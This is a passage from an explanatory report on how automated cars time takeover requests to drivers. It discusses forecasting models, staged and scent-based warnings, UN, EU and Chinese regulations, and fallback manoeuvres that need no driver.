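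Frequent false alarms can also slow the driver's response, because someone who has repeatedly looked up and found nothing wrong has good reason not to hurry the next time. This is the start of what Lee and See call disuse. Very early requests carry a similar risk because they can look like false alarms. A forecast fitted before the driver lost confidence in the alerts would then predict a faster response than the driver will give.

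Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is also called *positive predictive value*. CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, has told a UN working group on drowsiness and distraction warnings that it sees no need to add this measure to the requirements for drowsiness warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Leaving it out would keep testing simpler, but a system that warned constantly would pass a test that counts only how many drowsy drivers it detects.

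### Trials that changed the handover

Most forecasting research uses recordings of past takeovers. To find out whether a forecast helps, researchers have to change what the car does and measure how the driver then performs.

In two papers from 2021, Li and colleagues adapted the time budget to distracted and fatigued drivers by setting it to the driver's takeover time plus a margin. Liang and colleagues report that one of the papers compared margins of three, four, five and six seconds, and that four was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a budget of about 6.7 seconds, close to the seven that experimenters often use. The comparison helps show how much time drivers need after their first input, but not whether they do better with an adapted budget than with a generous one that is the same for everybody.

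An adaptive budget also needs inputs that the car can measure before the request. Liang and colleagues rate information about the traffic and the automation as widely validated, and a driver's profile and history as moderately validated. Their review gives carmakers choosing sensors inconsistent guidance on gaze, which the text describes as ready for use in cars but a table lists as still emerging.

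#### Preparing the driver in stages

A two-stage warning first alerts the driver to a possible takeover and later requests one. Tan and Zhang cite a 2021 study by Ma and colleagues in which drivers who had an early warning of a hazard understood the situation better and braked or steered sooner after the takeover request. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which drivers braked faster when a display showed how uncertain the system was. Drivers received extra information in both studies, and they also had extra time in the first.

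A *monitoring request* asks the driver to watch the road without taking control. Lu and colleagues tested one with 41 people in a simulator (*Beyond Mere Take-Over Requests*, 2019). The request came 12 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian crossing, and a takeover request followed seven seconds later if somebody was crossing. In the comparison drive, people received only the takeover request, five seconds before they would hit the pedestrian. With the monitoring request, people looked at the road, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer minimum time to collision.

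The people who did better had seven more seconds to look, so the benefit may come from the extra time and not from the two stages. But when a car approaches a crossing, it is not yet certain whether anybody will step out, so a takeover request at 12 seconds would often be unnecessary. A request to look up takes the driver little effort to follow. Monitoring requests are therefore most useful for hazards that are likely but not certain.

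In a third drive, people received the monitoring request but not the takeover request. They responded later than when they received both, and got closer to a collision. They had apparently learned to look up and wait for the next instruction, much as Victor's test-track drivers watched the obstacle and expected the car to steer. A staged warning can therefore improve handovers when the car detects that one is needed, but slow drivers' responses when it doesn't.

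The best evidence on feedback from driver monitoring comes from studies of Level 2 automation. In Victor's experiments, reminders changed where drivers looked but did not reliably make them ready to act.

#### Scent as an early warning

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, from November 2026, describes a small trial that combined peppermint scent with sound. After 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving in a simulator, people had to take over at 90 km/h because of a stationary vehicle ahead. The takeover request was always a beep. In one arrangement, an experimenter received the cue to release the scent when the beep sounded, and in another, three seconds earlier.

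| Arrangement | Average takeover time | Collisions | Recalled smelling the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.8 s | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Scent cue with the beep | 3.2 s | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Scent cue 3 s before the beep | 2.1 s | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The early scent seems to have worked best, but only two of the eight people remembered smelling it. It is hard to see how a smell that most of them did not notice could have saved more than a second and a half, although the study asked about it only afterwards, so some may have noticed it and forgotten. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after its release, so when it was released at the beep, many drivers had probably begun to steer or brake before it reached them.

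Technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and two of the 18 participants completed all three arrangements. Each arrangement had its own fixed scenario, so the road situation may explain some of the differences. If early scent made no difference compared with the beep alone, chance would still produce a gap in collisions at least this large about two times in three. The researchers rightly present the results as hypotheses to test. They also mention an earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which 60 people woke from light sleep to peppermint combined with sound and vibration.

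#### Benefits that exist only in calculations

Sun's particle filter could have warned of most collisions at least a second in advance, but this figure comes from recordings, and no driver received a warning. A real warning would have changed what the driver did next, perhaps by prompting earlier braking or by startling someone who was about to steer clear. Tan and Zhang likewise suggest using their equations to choose when a car should announce a motorway exit, but they tested only whether the equations predicted takeover times.

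No published trial appears to have used a personal model to time handovers and compared this with fixed timing. A feasible trial would randomly assign drivers to a fixed time budget, one based on the general average, or one based on their own earlier takeovers. It would need about 1,100 takeovers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in late takeovers from 4% to 2%. Sun and colleagues recorded 1,312 in a single simulator experiment, although repeated takeovers by the same people provide less information than takeovers by different people.

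### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157*, issued by UNECE, the UN commission that sets common vehicle standards, contains the main international rules for Level 3 motorway driving. It covers automated lane keeping. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations records. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

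If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must start its fallback manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless it has a severe fault. Given ten seconds, the slower driver in the example would be late about 1% of the time. When a planned event such as an exit is ahead, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it. At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's target maximum for a fallback manoeuvre. The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

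The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed. But a person absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head, so the driver who needed seven seconds to brake in the motorway scene would count as available.

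According to UNECE, Regulation 157 also requires built-in screens to stop showing films and other distractions as soon as the car issues a takeover request. But a film on the driver's own phone keeps playing, and using a handheld device delays takeovers more than any other side task.

#### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations also cover systems that need a human fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that such a system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. A UN official expects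 the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring after the car goes on sale and on a *safety case*, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. A manufacturer could therefore base part of its safety case on a personal model. It would have to show that the model works for a new owner on the first day, for anyone who borrows the car, and for the same owner a year later. No published experiment on personal models covers all three cases.

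The safety case may also matter after a crash. Liang and colleagues point out that a time budget contains an assumption about what the driver can do, and that a crash after too short a budget may result from the system's design as well as the driver's behaviour. With an adaptive budget, investigators would need records of both the forecast and the request. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. Shortening the budget because the driver is forecast to respond quickly comes close to passing on that responsibility.

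#### Europe and China

The European Commission requires distraction-warning systems to monitor the driver's gaze day and night. Above 50 km/h, they must warn a driver who looks down for longer than about 3.5 seconds. This limit suits someone who is supposed to be driving or supervising, but a Level 3 user may look down for an hour. For automated cars, the EU instead requires *driver availability monitoring*. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle worked on performance requirements and tests for it in *Driver Availability Monitoring Systems (DAMS)* (2021). Fully automated vehicles are exempt because they do not depend on a driver (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022).

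Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers, cannot ban a car but can lower its score. Its driver-monitoring tests cover long glances, phone use, drowsiness, unresponsive drivers, and repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds away from the road within half a minute. This last pattern went undetected in the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio. The tests assess whether the car recognises the driver's state, not whether it predicts how long that driver would take to resume control.

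In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that looking towards the road does not guarantee that a driver is mentally ready. The objection concerns Level 2, but it also applies to any Level 3 car that checks readiness through gaze alone, however accurately it detects gaze.

China has gone further towards requiring an assessment of readiness. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and 4 cars, buses and lorries. Lin (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's capacity to take over. If regulators interpret "capacity" strictly, the car will have to distinguish a driver who could take over in time from one who is merely awake, and checking for blinks will not be enough. The standard does not require a model fitted to the individual.

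Manufacturers must also tell users the system's level, its limits and when their role changes, both in the manual and on the website or the car's display. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) describes the standard's user training and information as measures against misuse and over-trust. In Victor's experiments, a class on the car's limitations did not reliably prevent crashes, so these measures may help less than the monitoring.

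### Whether adapting to inattention invites more of it

Giving slow drivers more time makes it safer to be slow, so drivers could become more absorbed in their side tasks, especially if they notice that the car always leaves them enough time. Liang and colleagues warn that overly cautious time budgets can reduce engagement and encourage complacency. Lu's drivers waited for the takeover request after a request to monitor, which shows that people can come to depend on a helpful warning within a single experiment.

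At Level 3, a driver who reads more breaks no rule, and planned handovers may still become safer. The danger is in sudden handovers. Suppose a driver's median takeover time is two seconds when half attending to the road and four seconds when absorbed in a film, and the driver spends half the journey in each state. If the car always gives eight seconds' warning, the driver is late in 2.1% of planned handovers. When a sudden failure leaves three seconds, the driver is late 46% of the time.

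Now suppose the car adapts its planned requests so that the driver is late only 1% of the time in either state, and that the driver responds by watching films for 90% of the journey.

| Kind of handover | Late with a fixed budget | Late with an adaptive budget and more films |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Sudden, with 3 s available | 46% | 70% |

If more than about one handover in 23 is sudden, the adaptive car has more late takeovers overall. A late takeover is also likely to do more harm after a sudden failure than at an exit, because a car that misses an exit can drive on or stop. How much real drivers would change their habits is unknown. Large's commuters looked at the road less as the week went on even though the car did not adapt to them, so some of the change would probably happen without an adaptive car.

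Carmakers could try to discourage inattention, for instance by having the car limit its speed or block films when it estimates that the driver would respond slowly. This would give drivers a reason to stay ready, but also to fool the monitor, as the Autopilot drivers in the IIHS study partly learned to do. A Level 3 driver could glance up every 25 seconds just to keep the film running.

A trial of adaptive timing would therefore have to last for weeks and include a few sudden handovers near the end. A single session could show how well the timing works for drivers' current habits, but not what habits it creates.

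### A fallback manoeuvre that needs no driver

Carmakers could instead improve what the car does when nobody takes over. In the motorway scene, the wreck is 240 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres a second. Braking at 2.25 metres per second squared, far more gently than in an emergency stop, would halt the car 40 metres before the wreck without the driver's help. The driver would then have to look round and drive past the wreck from a standstill, but the wreck would no longer limit the time they had to do it.

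The advantage is even clearer when the car detects a hazard suddenly. If the hazard is 90 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 75 metres. A driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 116 metres, and so hits the hazard. The car covers 60 of those metres before the driver acts, and a forecast of the driver's response cannot make up for that distance.

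This works only if the car can still detect the hazard and control its brakes. It therefore needs a second sensor in case the radar fails, as well as backup brakes and steering. These add to the costs that have already driven several carmakers away from Level 3. Neither approach works after a silent failure, because a car that does not detect the problem will not start a fallback manoeuvre or issue a takeover request.

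Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, so a better manoeuvre would take the car to the shoulder or keep it moving slowly to the next exit. To do this, the car has to change lanes and judge gaps, perhaps with a failed sensor, which is much harder than braking in a straight line. A car that could always reach safety this way would in effect be Level 4.

European regulators have started with automated valet parking, where stopping is easiest. The EU limits sales of driverless vehicles to 1,500 of each type a year, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out the technical requirements for lifting that limit for automated valet parking. These cars drive themselves in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. At the end of the trip, the car must stop and remain stationary before the system switches off. The driver takes over a parked car, so there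 is no need to predict how long the takeover will take. Motorways have long stretches without such stopping places, particularly in tunnels and roadworks.

A forecast of the driver's readiness would still be useful in a car with a good fallback manoeuvre. It could help the car choose a convenient moment to ask the driver to take over, and avoid stopping when the driver needs only another two seconds. With the fallback in place, forecast errors would cause a delay or an unnecessary stop more often than a crash. For safety, the fallback manoeuvre should take priority, because it also protects people whom a personal model cannot predict, such as a new owner, a friend who has borrowed the car, or a driver who never responds.
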